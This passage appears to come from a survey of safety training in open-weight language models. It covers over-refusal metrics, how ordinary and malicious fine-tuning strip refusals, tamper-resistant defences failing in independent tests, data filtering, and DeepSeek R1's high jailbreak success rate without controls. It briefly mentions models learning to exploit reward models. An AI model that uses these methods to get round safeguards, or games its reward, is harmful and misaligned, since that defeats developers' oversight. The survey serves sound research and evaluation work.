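This version complied fully with 64% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and refused almost none of the safe ones. It still refused nearly a quarter of the unsafe prompts, perhaps because its training data, like Vicuna's, included another model's refusals.

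In *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), Mistral AI explained why it released open models. It argued that developers who have the weights can choose the guardrails and editorial tone that suit their product, instead of accepting the choices and biases of a closed model's provider. Mistral also believed that a community working on open models was the surest way to resist censorship and bias, and that open models would help public institutions and companies audit AI systems and detect misuse.

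The first argument is somewhat persuasive. A tool for novelists and a homework helper need different limits, and Llama 2-Chat shows how poorly a single default can suit different uses. But the argument depends on a developer adding guardrails before users reach the model, and anyone could download the instruction-tuned model and talk to it directly.

Röttger objected mainly to how Mistral handled the release. In 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*, he said the company had neither evaluated safety nor mentioned it publicly, or had kept its evaluations private. He argued that if Mistral meant to share an unmoderated model, it should have said so from the start. According to 404 Media, the company added its notice about moderation only after he had posted examples of the model's answers. Mistral could add a warning to its website,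 but it could not recall the files because it had distributed the model through peer-to-peer file sharing.

Mistral then offered an optional safety system prompt, which told the model to avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced or negative content. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) reported that with this prompt the model declined all 175 unsafe questions in the test. It still answered a question about killing a Linux process, which the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat refused when given its own system prompt. Without system prompts, both models answered that question correctly.

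The safety prompt lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability scored out of 10, from 6.84 to 6.58, while Meta's prompt lowered it to 6.38. The model looked less safe on XSTest than on Mistral's own questions. It still fully complied with seven of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, and it treated similar requests inconsistently, refusing to justify discrimination against some groups while arguing for it against others.

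A system prompt is only text, so a developer can tailor it without retraining the model. Anyone running the model can also delete it, whereas removing trained refusal takes some work.

Jiang and colleagues also showed that the model could screen text for a developer by classifying prompts and answers as acceptable or as belonging to a harmful category. On a test set that Mistral put together itself, 99.4% of the items the model classified as acceptable were acceptable, and it passed 95.6% of all acceptable items.

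A year later Mistral AI was still putting protections outside the main model. Its *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) introduced a separate classifier that sorts text into nine categories. Developers could adapt the classifier to their own safety standards.

### Llama 3 measures violations and false refusals together

Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024 and a version with 405 billion parameters in July. By then it was judging safety tuning by two numbers:

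violation rate = unsafe answers / answers to harmful prompts

false refusal rate = refusals / answers to harmless prompts

A model that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero and a false refusal rate of 100%. It would look perfect if judged by its violation rate alone, much as Llama 2-Chat with its original system prompt looked almost perfect on XSTest's unsafe questions. With both rates, a developer can tell whether a change has taught the model to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones or has only made it more cautious.

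Meta also trained Llama 3 on borderline prompts, which look harmful but deserve an answer, alongside adversarial prompts that the model should decline. If the word "kill" appears in both kinds of prompt, it no longer predicts the right response by itself. Röttger and colleagues had suggested this kind of remedy for lexical overfitting.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 needed a larger share of safety examples in its data mix than the 70-billion-parameter model to reach similar safety, and the larger model was better at telling borderline prompts from adversarial ones. Greater size seems to help within one family and recipe, but it does not guarantee good judgement. The largest Llama 2-Chat refused far more safe prompts than the much smaller Mistral 7B.

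Llama 3 also used a simpler form of preference training. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, Meta tried the reinforcement-learning method it had used for Llama 2 but found that direct preference optimization (DPO) needed less computing power for large models and performed better. DPO trains the language model on pairs of answers without asking a separate reward model for a score at each step. For a chosen answer A and a rejected answer B, it minimises

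loss = −log σ(β [log(π(A) / π_0(A)) − log(π(B) / π_0(B))])

where π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and π_0 is the probability from a fixed earlier version. The loss falls when A becomes more likely and B less likely, relative to that earlier version. The constant β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point.

This formula cannot include Llama 2's rule for choosing which of two rewards counts, so the balance between caution and helpfulness depends on the mix of pairs instead. Borderline prompts therefore matter more, and an outsider would mainly need to see the safety data.

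Meta kept that data and its safety test prompts private, and it did not name the competing models in its comparisons. Readers could follow the reasoning behind the tuning, but Meta acknowledged that outsiders could not reproduce its results. Alongside Llama 3, Meta published a new version of Llama Guard, its guard model.

### Gemma, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5

Google released its first Gemma models in February 2024. It had filtered the pretraining data to reduce unsafe text and remove some personal information, and then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. On about 400 prompts that tested basic safety, human raters preferred Gemma's answers to those of an updated version of Mistral 7B Instruct more often than not. This comparison ranks the two models but does not measure how often either gave unsafe answers.

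With Gemma 2, in June 2024, Google added tests of dangerous capabilities, including hacking and persuasion. For an open-weight model, testing what it can do matters at least as much as testing what it refuses to do, because somebody may later train the refusals away.

Alibaba fine-tuned Qwen2, released in June 2024, on more than 500,000 examples, some of them about safety, and then trained it with DPO. To make some of the preference pairs, Alibaba gave a language model a set of principles and had it write one answer that followed them and another that broke them. This is cheaper than paying annotators for each comparison, but any gaps in the principles, or mistakes the model makes in applying them, will carry over into the pairs.

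Alibaba then used prompts in several languages to measure how often the largest Qwen2 model gave harmful answers about illegal activity, fraud, pornography and privacy. It reported that the model did about as well as GPT-4 and much better than Mixtral 8x22B, a larger open-weight model from Mistral. Meta's safety work for Llama 2, by contrast, had concentrated on English.

For Qwen2.5, released in September 2024, Alibaba doubled the number of fine-tuning examples to more than a million and trained its reward model to score harmlessness along with truthfulness and helpfulness. The model gave a single score for all these qualities, so their relative weight depended on how people and models had labelled the examples. Alibaba did not release those labels, and Google also kept Gemma's safety data private.

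### Tülu 3 and OLMo publish the safety data

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released Tülu 3 in November 2024. Ai2 started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and published everything it added: the fine-tuning data, the preference data, the training code, the settings and the evaluation tools. It trained the models with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

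About 110,000 of the roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples dealt with safety. Some paired harmful requests, plain or disguised, with refusals, and others paired similar but harmless requests with proper answers. A further set covered questions that a model should decline or correct for reasons other than danger, such as a false assumption. Ai2's safety evaluation included XSTest, so it penalised over-refusal as well as compliance with harmful requests.

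With this material, another group can carry out experiments that Llama 2 and Llama 3 do not allow:

1. It can train the same base model with and without the safety examples, and measure what they change. Ai2 did this and found little effect on the model's other skills.
2. It can remove only the harmless look-alikes, and see whether over-refusal rises as the lexical explanation predicts.
3. When the finished model refuses a question about killing a process, it can search the data for similar wording, correct the examples and train again.

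Röttger and colleagues had a theory about how often "killing" appeared in harmful contexts in Llama 2's training data, but they couldn't check it because they didn't have the data.

Tülu 3 is built on a base model whose pretraining data Meta has not released. If an unsafe answer comes from something the model learned in pretraining, an outside group can train against the answer but cannot find its source. Ai2 published the pretraining text for its own first OLMo models in February 2024, along with the tools it had used to filter out toxic material and copies of the model saved during training. OLMo 2, released in November 2024, combined an open base model with the Tülu 3 recipe, giving researchers an almost complete record of how a safety-tuned model was made.

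Even with all the files, few groups can afford to repeat the pretraining, and most can realistically reproduce only the later stages on the smaller models. Some of the fine-tuning examples also came from closed models, and outsiders cannot determine why those models refused particular requests. This openness allows people who disagree with a claim about the safety tuning to test it, though it does not by itself make the model safer.

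### Methods, evidence and gaps by family

| Family | Safety training | Published evidence | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat (July 2023) | Written examples, separate safety and helpfulness rewards, context distillation, red-teaming | Human ratings on about 2,000 adversarial prompts; outside test of over-refusal | Training data private; red-teaming of English answers only; developer's own content standards |
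| Mistral 7B Instruct (September 2023) | No dedicated safety stage; optional system prompt | Developer's test on 175 unsafe prompts; outside test with and without the system prompt | No safety evaluation published at launch; system prompt easy to remove |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Fine-tuning and DPO, with adversarial and borderline prompts | Violation and false refusal rates side by side | Training data and test prompts private; competitors unnamed |
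| Gemma (2024) | Filtered pretraining data, fine-tuning, human feedback | Human preferences on about 400 safety prompts; capability tests for Gemma 2 | Safety data private; preferences do not give a violation rate |
| Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 (2024) | Fine-tuning and preference training; pairs written from principles for Qwen2, and harmlessness in the reward for Qwen2.5 | Qwen2's harmful-answer rates in four categories and several languages | Safety data and reward labels private |
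| Tülu 3 (November 2024) | About 110,000 public safety examples, then DPO | Public data, code and tests for both harmful compliance and over-refusal | Pretraining data of the Llama 3.1 base models private |
| OLMo (2024) | Filtered public pretraining data; Tülu 3 recipe for OLMo 2 | Data, code and intermediate copies of the model | Pretraining too costly for most groups to repeat; closed models wrote some examples |

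## 2023 to 2026: whether safety training survives later changes to a model

Meta, Google and Alibaba published safety results for their models as released. Many people change an open-weight model before they use it, by fine-tuning it on their own data, merging it with another model or compressing it to fit a smaller computer. Most of them probably just want a model that does their own task better. Since 2023, researchers have found that these changes can weaken a model's refusals even when the user doesn't intend to remove them.

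### Accidental loss through ordinary fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat as a well-meaning customer might, using Meta's recommended settings and going through each training set once. One set was Alpaca, the instructions and answers that Stanford researchers had used to turn the first LLaMA into an assistant. The paper also reports similar tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its API.

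The test consisted of 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that received a 5.

| Model | Harmless training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Alpaca (instructions) | 0.3% | 16.1% |
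| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Dolly (instructions) | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Llama 2-Chat still avoided the worst grade on more than 80% of the requests, so the training weakened its safeguards without removing them. But a customer who tested the new model only on their own task would have missed the change. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that builds a tutor for school pupils and assumes the original model's safety training will carry over.

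Both models' safety declined more on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other subjects. The developers' safety examples may have covered these subjects less well, or the pretraining text may have been responsible. Outsiders cannot easily check because Meta and OpenAI kept the data private.

Llama 2-Chat also generally lost more of its caution when the researchers departed from Meta's guidelines for training settings and made larger, less stable changes to the weights. More passes through the same data did not necessarily make the model more harmful, probably because an overtrained model also gets worse at writing harmful answers.

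### Why refusals fade when nobody intends it

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to minimise

loss = −Σ log p(answer | system prompt, request)

where the sum runs over the customer's examples. If those examples are all ordinary requests with helpful answers, nothing in this formula measures whether the model still refuses harmful ones. A change to the weights that makes the helpful answers more likely will lower the loss even if it also weakens refusal.

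Qi and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. The model may forget behaviour that is missing from the new examples, as neural networks often do. Or it may learn from the examples to put helpfulness first, because every request in them receives a cooperative answer. Their experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations, and both could be true.

One partial remedy is to mix refusals into the customer's data. When the researchers added 250 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 500 examples it was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%, still about four times the original rate. The researchers were not surprised that the rate stayed above the original, since OpenAI had used human feedback to train the model and their own fix added only written examples.

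Newer models have the same weakness. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters, mainly from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied more fully and were more specific and convincing. Harmless fine-tuning raised the scores and reduced the models' abilities only slightly. Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering.

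To get these figures, Hossain and colleagues searched over training settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model retained at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test. The 0.35 therefore shows how badly a well-meant project could turn out, and a typical one would probably do less damage.

Merging and compression can also impair safety, according to Casper and colleagues. Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them, so merging a safety-tuned model with one that has no safety tuning may weaken its refusals. Compression can mean quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, or pruning, which deletes some of the weights. Either may disturb the fairly small adjustments that safety tuning made. Researchers have concentrated on fine-tuning, and it is much less clear how often ordinary merging or compression makes a model less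 safe in practice. Someone who downloads a merged or compressed model can't assume that the original developer's test results still apply.

### What happens when someone removes safeguards on purpose

Hossain and colleagues, a group led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI, deliberately tampered with all 21 models. Each then scored above 0.74 for harmfulness in the worst case while keeping most of its general ability. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. They found that larger models had a wider gap in dangerous capabilities between their safeguarded and modified versions.

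The two findings are compatible. In a few further tests, Hossain and colleagues found models of 32 and 70 billion parameters about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones. But a larger model generally knows more and can do more, so removing its refusals makes more harmful knowledge and ability available. A safeguard that was adequate for a weak model because that model could do little harm may be inadequate for its successor.

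Before release, a developer can remove the safeguards from its own copy of a model and test what the model can then do, but few seem to have done so. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* notes that public disclosures from leading open-weight developers do not suggest rigorous testing of this kind. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported a fine-tuning test before release. That model was OpenAI's gpt-oss, the subject of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

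Saad Hossain, who led the 21-model study, said that existing defences did not yet appear strong enough to guarantee that a released model stays safe no matter who modifies it. His colleague Sirisha Rambhatla added that the weaknesses may not be unique to open models, which she considers essential for research and accountability. Both comments appear in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

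### Training a model to resist tampering

Ordinary safety tuning prepares a model for harmful requests, while tamper-resistant training also tries to prepare it for harmful changes to its weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

1. Give the model a conventional safeguard, such as refusal training or a procedure that suppresses hazardous knowledge.
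2. Simulate someone fine-tuning the model to undo that safeguard.
3. Measure how unsafe the altered model has become.
4. Adjust the original weights so that the same tampering would produce a safer result.
5. At the same time, penalise any loss of ability on ordinary text.
6. Repeat with other simulated attacks.

In symbols, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

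Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after simulated tampering, and the average is over many such attacks. L_TR is high when the tampered model is unsafe, and L_retain is high when the untampered model has lost useful ability. The two λ constants set how much each loss counts. Calculating exactly how every original weight affects the outcome of a whole attack may not be feasible, so the researchers approximated the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights.

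The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's training go as badly as possible, it went badly for the first few steps (updates to the weights, each based on a small batch of examples) and then quickly recovered. When they instead trained the tampered model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word in hazardous text, the simulated attack eventually failed at every step.

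The method is meant to stop an attacker limited to, say, 500 steps of fine-tuning. It does not cover one who could spend a large fraction of the original training cost, since that attacker could train a model without safeguards anyway. The researchers tested it against up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, many of which they had not used in training. They reported that the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps and that the model kept its harmless abilities.

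### How the claims held up under other tests

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) checked the claims made for TAR and another defence, Representation Noising, which tries to turn a model's internal processing of harmful text into random noise. TAR's developers had at that point claimed resistance for up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. Representation Noising's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

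Qi and colleagues tested Representation Noising with the original researchers' model, code, data and settings, except that they randomly shuffled the training examples. Across five runs, some results matched the published ones, but at two of the training settings the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as an ordinary Llama 2-Chat given the same fine-tuning. TAR also failed under repeated runs. Small differences in the training software, the settings or the format of the test questions could also change whether a defense appeared to work.

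A defence that usually works may therefore offer little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt to remove a safeguard has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is about 67%, by the same arithmetic as for the LLaMA leak. For a company that fine-tunes a model once with no bad intentions, the chance is still 20%. Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety, which matters for the company, from worst-case security, which matters against a persistent attacker. Most research on durable safeguards claims worst-case security. Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, like the ratings for safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and the rating does not cover other tools or a longer attempt.

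Hossain and colleagues later ran the same tests on several defences. A version of Llama 3 8B Instruct protected with TAR had a worst-case harmfulness score 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's. But before any tampering, it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 0.45 for the unprotected model. Some of this drop came from answers in the wrong format, though the model also got more questions wrong. When the researchers themselves applied TAR to three models, it slightly reduced average harmfulness in one and had no effect on the others.

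Other defences mostly did no better. Two methods reduced Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, and even so, malicious tampering still made those models harmful. Another method, CRL, made no real difference to harmfulness after deliberate tampering, but it cut the average harmfulness score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26.

Some defences also helped in a milder test, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful material in the training data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of a defence called Booster, it lowered one Qwen3 model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. It helped a Llama base model much less, and no defence they tuned this way held up against full-strength tampering. The milder test is closer to what happens when a company trains a model on data it hasn't cleaned properly. Defences that fail against determined attackers might therefore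 still be worth using to prevent accidents, provided they don't reduce the model's abilities too much.

A developer's ordinary post-training does not reliably make a model less harmful after tampering. In the Qwen3 family, the post-trained models generally ended up somewhat less harmful after tampering than their base models. In the Llama 3 family, the instruction-tuned models ended up more harmful than their base models, apparently because they wrote better answers once they complied with harmful requests.

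Casper and colleagues similarly report that, across the wider research, papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best methods withstand several hundred training steps in independent tests. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

### Leaving the knowledge out

These methods try to suppress what the model has already learned, and further training can bring it back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore tried filtering hazardous material out of the pretraining data, so that the model would have no hazardous knowledge to recover.

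The filter targeted text about biology related to biological weapons. It first searched each document for terms from a list that another language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples, could then check the rest and return the harmless ones to the training data. This should remove documents on hazardous techniques without losing all those that mention pathogens only in passing.

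The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (small pieces of text). They trained one on unfiltered data and another only on documents that had passed the keyword search, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. For a third, they added the classifier in the last stage of training only, which reduced the share removed in that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. Because the models were otherwise nearly the same, differences between them give fairly direct evidence about the filtering.

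O'Brien and colleagues avoided handling dangerous material by testing for expert knowledge that is related to the hazard but harmless itself. The standard test, WMDP-Bio, has four answers to each question, and they found that always choosing the longest scored 46%. They therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version.

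They then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Filtering remained substantially effective throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the best defences applied after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful material. Filtering has a considerable advantage for well-meaning customers because it leaves no hidden knowledge for ordinary fine-tuning to uncover.

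O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated ability in tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. However, they left virology and medical genomics out of their general tests because these subjects overlap with the hazard, so the results provide little evidence of what a vaccine researcher would lose. The models also performed well below others of their size, and none had gone through instruction tuning. No one has yet shown that the method works equally well on a much larger model.

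Even 10,000 steps is a small number. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data may be the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests, which are a harmless substitute, cost over $200,000 to make, and assembling truly hazardous material should take more expertise. Nobody has established how much effort it would take to defeat the filter.

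### When the prompt supplies the missing information

Filtering the training data removes facts from what a model learns, but the model can still use those facts when they appear in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, the model had to answer from what it had learned in training. In the open-book version, the prompt included the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book questions.

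This matters more as people connect models to search engines. The researchers suggest that a model with search may add little if the user could have found and read the same source. But experts search better than novices, and a model that already understands a field may likewise find and combine sources better than one that doesn't. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

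Circuit breaking made the models worse at using hazardous information even when the prompt contained it, so it complements filtering. The two together also protected better against some other attacks than either did alone. But no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning when the prompt also contained the hazardous information. Adding deliberately false biology documents to the training data produced no convincing improvement over filtering alone.

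A company that hosts its model could use the same weakness to its advantage by training the model without the hazardous knowledge and connecting it to a specialist database only for trusted users.

### Why biology is easier to filter than cybersecurity

Filtering training data suits advanced biology because much of the subject consists of specific findings that appear in a small share of the text, whereas a model can be toxic without specialist knowledge. Some models trained on data filtered to remove toxic text were easier to prompt into producing it than unfiltered models, possibly because they had learned less about what to avoid.

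Cybersecurity falls between these cases. A filter could remove collections of known attacks, but a model also learns how software fails from ordinary code, manuals and bug reports. A programmer checking that a program handles unexpected input safely needs much the same understanding as an attacker looking for a mistake to exploit. Filtering out everything that teaches this skill would probably make the model worse at programming and at defending systems, two of the things people most want from it. If the developer kept that material, the model might be able to work out much of what the filter had removed.

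Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering training data can limit harmful abilities, such as hacking, that are closely tied to beneficial ones. *Deep Ignorance* tested filtering only in biology, so it does not answer the question. For now, a developer worried about hacking has to rely more on training the model to refuse, which further training can undo.

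## 2025: rapid releases from China and OpenAI's gpt-oss

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students, and OpenAI's closed o1 scored 79.2%. Five more major open-weight releases followed that year, four from Chinese developers and one from OpenAI.

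| Release in 2025 | Developer | Parameters of the largest model, total (active) | Safety results in the developer's own reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, January | DeepSeek | 671 billion (37 billion) | None at first; an evaluation added in September |
| Qwen3, April | Alibaba | 235 billion (22 billion) | None |
| Kimi K2, July | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion (32 billion) | Automated red-teaming |
| GLM-4.5, July | Zhipu AI, now Z.AI | 355 billion (32 billion) | A multiple-choice safety test |
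| gpt-oss, August | OpenAI | 117 billion (5 billion) | Tests of refusals, and a worst-case fine-tuning test |
| V3.2, December | DeepSeek | 671 billion (37 billion) | None |

### Where harmlessness entered R1's training

DeepSeek first tried to train a reasoning model without any human examples of reasoning. It trained the base model of V3, released a month earlier, using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same competition. R1-Zero was rewarded only for correct answers and for setting out its work in the required format, so the training did not discourage harmful answers. Its reasoning was also hard to read and switched between Chinese and English.

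For R1 itself, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and trained it in four stages.

1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, which combined the best answers from the second stage with writing and other general tasks.
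4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as for correct reasoning.

DeepSeek used a separate reward for harmlessness only in the last 400 of the fourth stage's 1,700 steps, when it introduced rewards based on preferences. It kept this part short because it found that with longer training the language model could learn to exploit the reward models' mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, adds that such rewards became feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. R1 may also have learned to refuse some requests in the third stage, because DeepSeek reused examples from V3's fine-tuning there.

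To score harmlessness, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. It then used 12,000 prompts about harm in the final stage, alongside 66,000 about helpfulness. For each prompt, R1 wrote a group of answers, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average:

advantage of answer i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

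Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a harmful request, and four safe ones score 1 while the rest score 0. Each safe answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each unsafe one about −0.58, so refusing becomes more likely. If all 16 answers are equally unsafe, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The method can strengthen caution that the model already shows some of the time, but it does little against attacks that always succeed.

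DeepSeek judged helpfulness by the final answer alone, but judged harmlessness by both the reasoning and the answer. This was sensible because a reasoning model can write out a dangerous method while deciding whether to refuse, and anyone running the weights can read it.

### Distilled versions without the final stage

DeepSeek also released six smaller models, which it made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples from the third stage. It expected reinforcement learning to improve them considerably, but left that step to other researchers because it wanted to show what distillation could achieve by itself.

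The smaller models therefore missed the only training stage that rewarded harmlessness. Five of them started from base models, so any safe behavior they had came from refusals among the examples. The sixth started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already safety-tuned, but Qi and colleagues had shown in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken such tuning. DeepSeek published mathematics, science and coding scores for these models but left them out of its safety evaluation. Far more people can run a model with 8 billion parameters than one with 671 billion, so many users of "DeepSeek R1" were probably running one of the smaller models.

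### The safety evaluation of September 2025

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper almost eight months after the model's release. The January version contained no safety evaluation. DeepSeek added one after comments from the journal's reviewers.

DeepSeek tested R1 both alone and with the safety controls used in its own service. When a user's message matches a list of risky keywords, DeepSeek's V3 model checks the conversation against 11 written safety standards, and the service can retract the answer. These controls don't come with the downloadable model, but DeepSeek published the review instructions and advised other hosts to build something similar.

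DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. It then combined them with 2,232 jailbreak templates, wordings meant to get around a model's safety training. GPT-4o graded the answers, and in a sample its grades matched human grades more than 95% of the time.

| Model and questions | Unsafe answers, model alone | Unsafe answers, with controls | Refusals, model alone | Refusals, with controls |
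|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, direct questions | 25.2% | 8.5% | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| R1, jailbreaks | 85.9% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 87.3% |
| V3, direct questions | 17.6% | 5.3% | 8.1% | 25.4% |
| V3, jailbreaks | 36.4% | 2.3% | 8.9% | 46.5% |

The jailbreaks rarely worked on DeepSeek's own service, but they worked six times out of seven on a private copy of R1. They worked much less often on V3, which shares R1's base model, so something in R1's later training must have made it easier to manipulate. DeepSeek didn't establish what that was, but it warned that R1's stronger reasoning could make a dangerous plan more practical once a jailbreak succeeded.

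The controls worked largely by blocking answers. The test included only risky questions, so it did not measure how often the controls would interrupt harmless conversations.

DeepSeek described R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the level of GPT-4o's May 2024 version, and its figures for direct questions support that. It also wrote that R1 handled questions about crime exceptionally well. This was true only with the controls on, when 6.6% of those answers were unsafe. Without the controls, 28.9% were unsafe, a higher rate than for questions about discrimination or ethics.

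On six public benchmarks, where a higher score is safer, R1 averaged 95.0 with the controls and 85.9 without. The whole difference comes from HarmBench, where R1's score fell from 89.3 to 35.0. DeepSeek attributed the low score to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics, so the 35.0 makes the model look more dangerous than it was. Without the controls, R1's HarmBench score rose to 58 when graders saw only its final answers, which supports DeepSeek's decision to judge the reasoning.

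The results across 50 languages were more encouraging. R1 earned 74.2% of the available points for safe answers on its own and 85.9% with the controls. Even without the controls, it scored at least 60% in every language.

DeepSeek wrote and ran most of these tests itself, but it seems to have had little reason to invent an 85.9% failure rate for its own product. The bigger limitation is that it measured how R1 answered but did not test how much the model could help someone cause serious harm. It also did not test what would happen after fine-tuning, which it acknowledged could compromise the model's protections.

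### What the Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 reports disclosed

Alibaba disclosed less about safety for Qwen3 than for Qwen2, for which it had reported rates of harmful answers in several languages. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists safety among the labels Alibaba attached to its pretraining text. It describes preference training for helpfulness, engagement and style, and gives no results on harmful requests. In September Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a separate family of guard models that a host can run alongside Qwen3 or any other model.

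Moonshot AI explained how it had trained Kimi K2 to resist jailbreaks. People wrote initial prompts about violence, fraud, discrimination and similar risks. One model then rewrote these into more elaborate attacks, K2 answered, and another model judged whether the answer was acceptable. Moonshot also put K2 and several DeepSeek and Qwen models through automated red-teaming and reported how often each passed. The results showed which kinds of attack worked, but automated red-teaming covers only the weaknesses it is set up to look for.

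*GLM-4.5* (2025), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, evaluates safety with SafetyBench, a set of more than 11,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as bias, privacy and physical health. This is a weak test of an assistant because a model can know which of four options people consider safest and still write a harmful answer when someone asks for one.

None of the three developers reported retraining its model to see how dangerous it could become.

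### gpt-oss: a delay, filtered data and a written policy

OpenAI had planned an early summer release for its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release in June, and on 11 July he postponed it again without setting a new date. This time he said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that it could not pull the weights back once they were out. Moonshot released Kimi K2 the same day.

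OpenAI published gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August. According to *LLMs4All*, the larger model came close to OpenAI's closed o4-mini on core reasoning tests and could run on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one needed only 16 gigabytes, which many home computers have.

OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss began with the pretraining data. It reused a filter from GPT-4o to remove hazardous material, especially about biological threats, and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. To test the effect of these cuts, OpenAI trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, which had learned from the full datasets, to stop refusing requests, then compared them. The two did about equally well on biology, so the cuts had no substantial effect.

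This result is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' success with filtering. They removed nearly every document on their chosen subject, while OpenAI's comparison tested halving datasets. A model trained on half of the textbooks on a subject can still learn most of the material they share.

OpenAI then trained gpt-oss with a method called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy. It works roughly like this:

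1. The developer writes a policy that says which requests a model should refuse, answer or answer with care.
2. A reasoning model receives the policy along with a request, and works out in writing which rules apply before it answers.
3. A second model, which can also see the policy, keeps the examples that follow it well.
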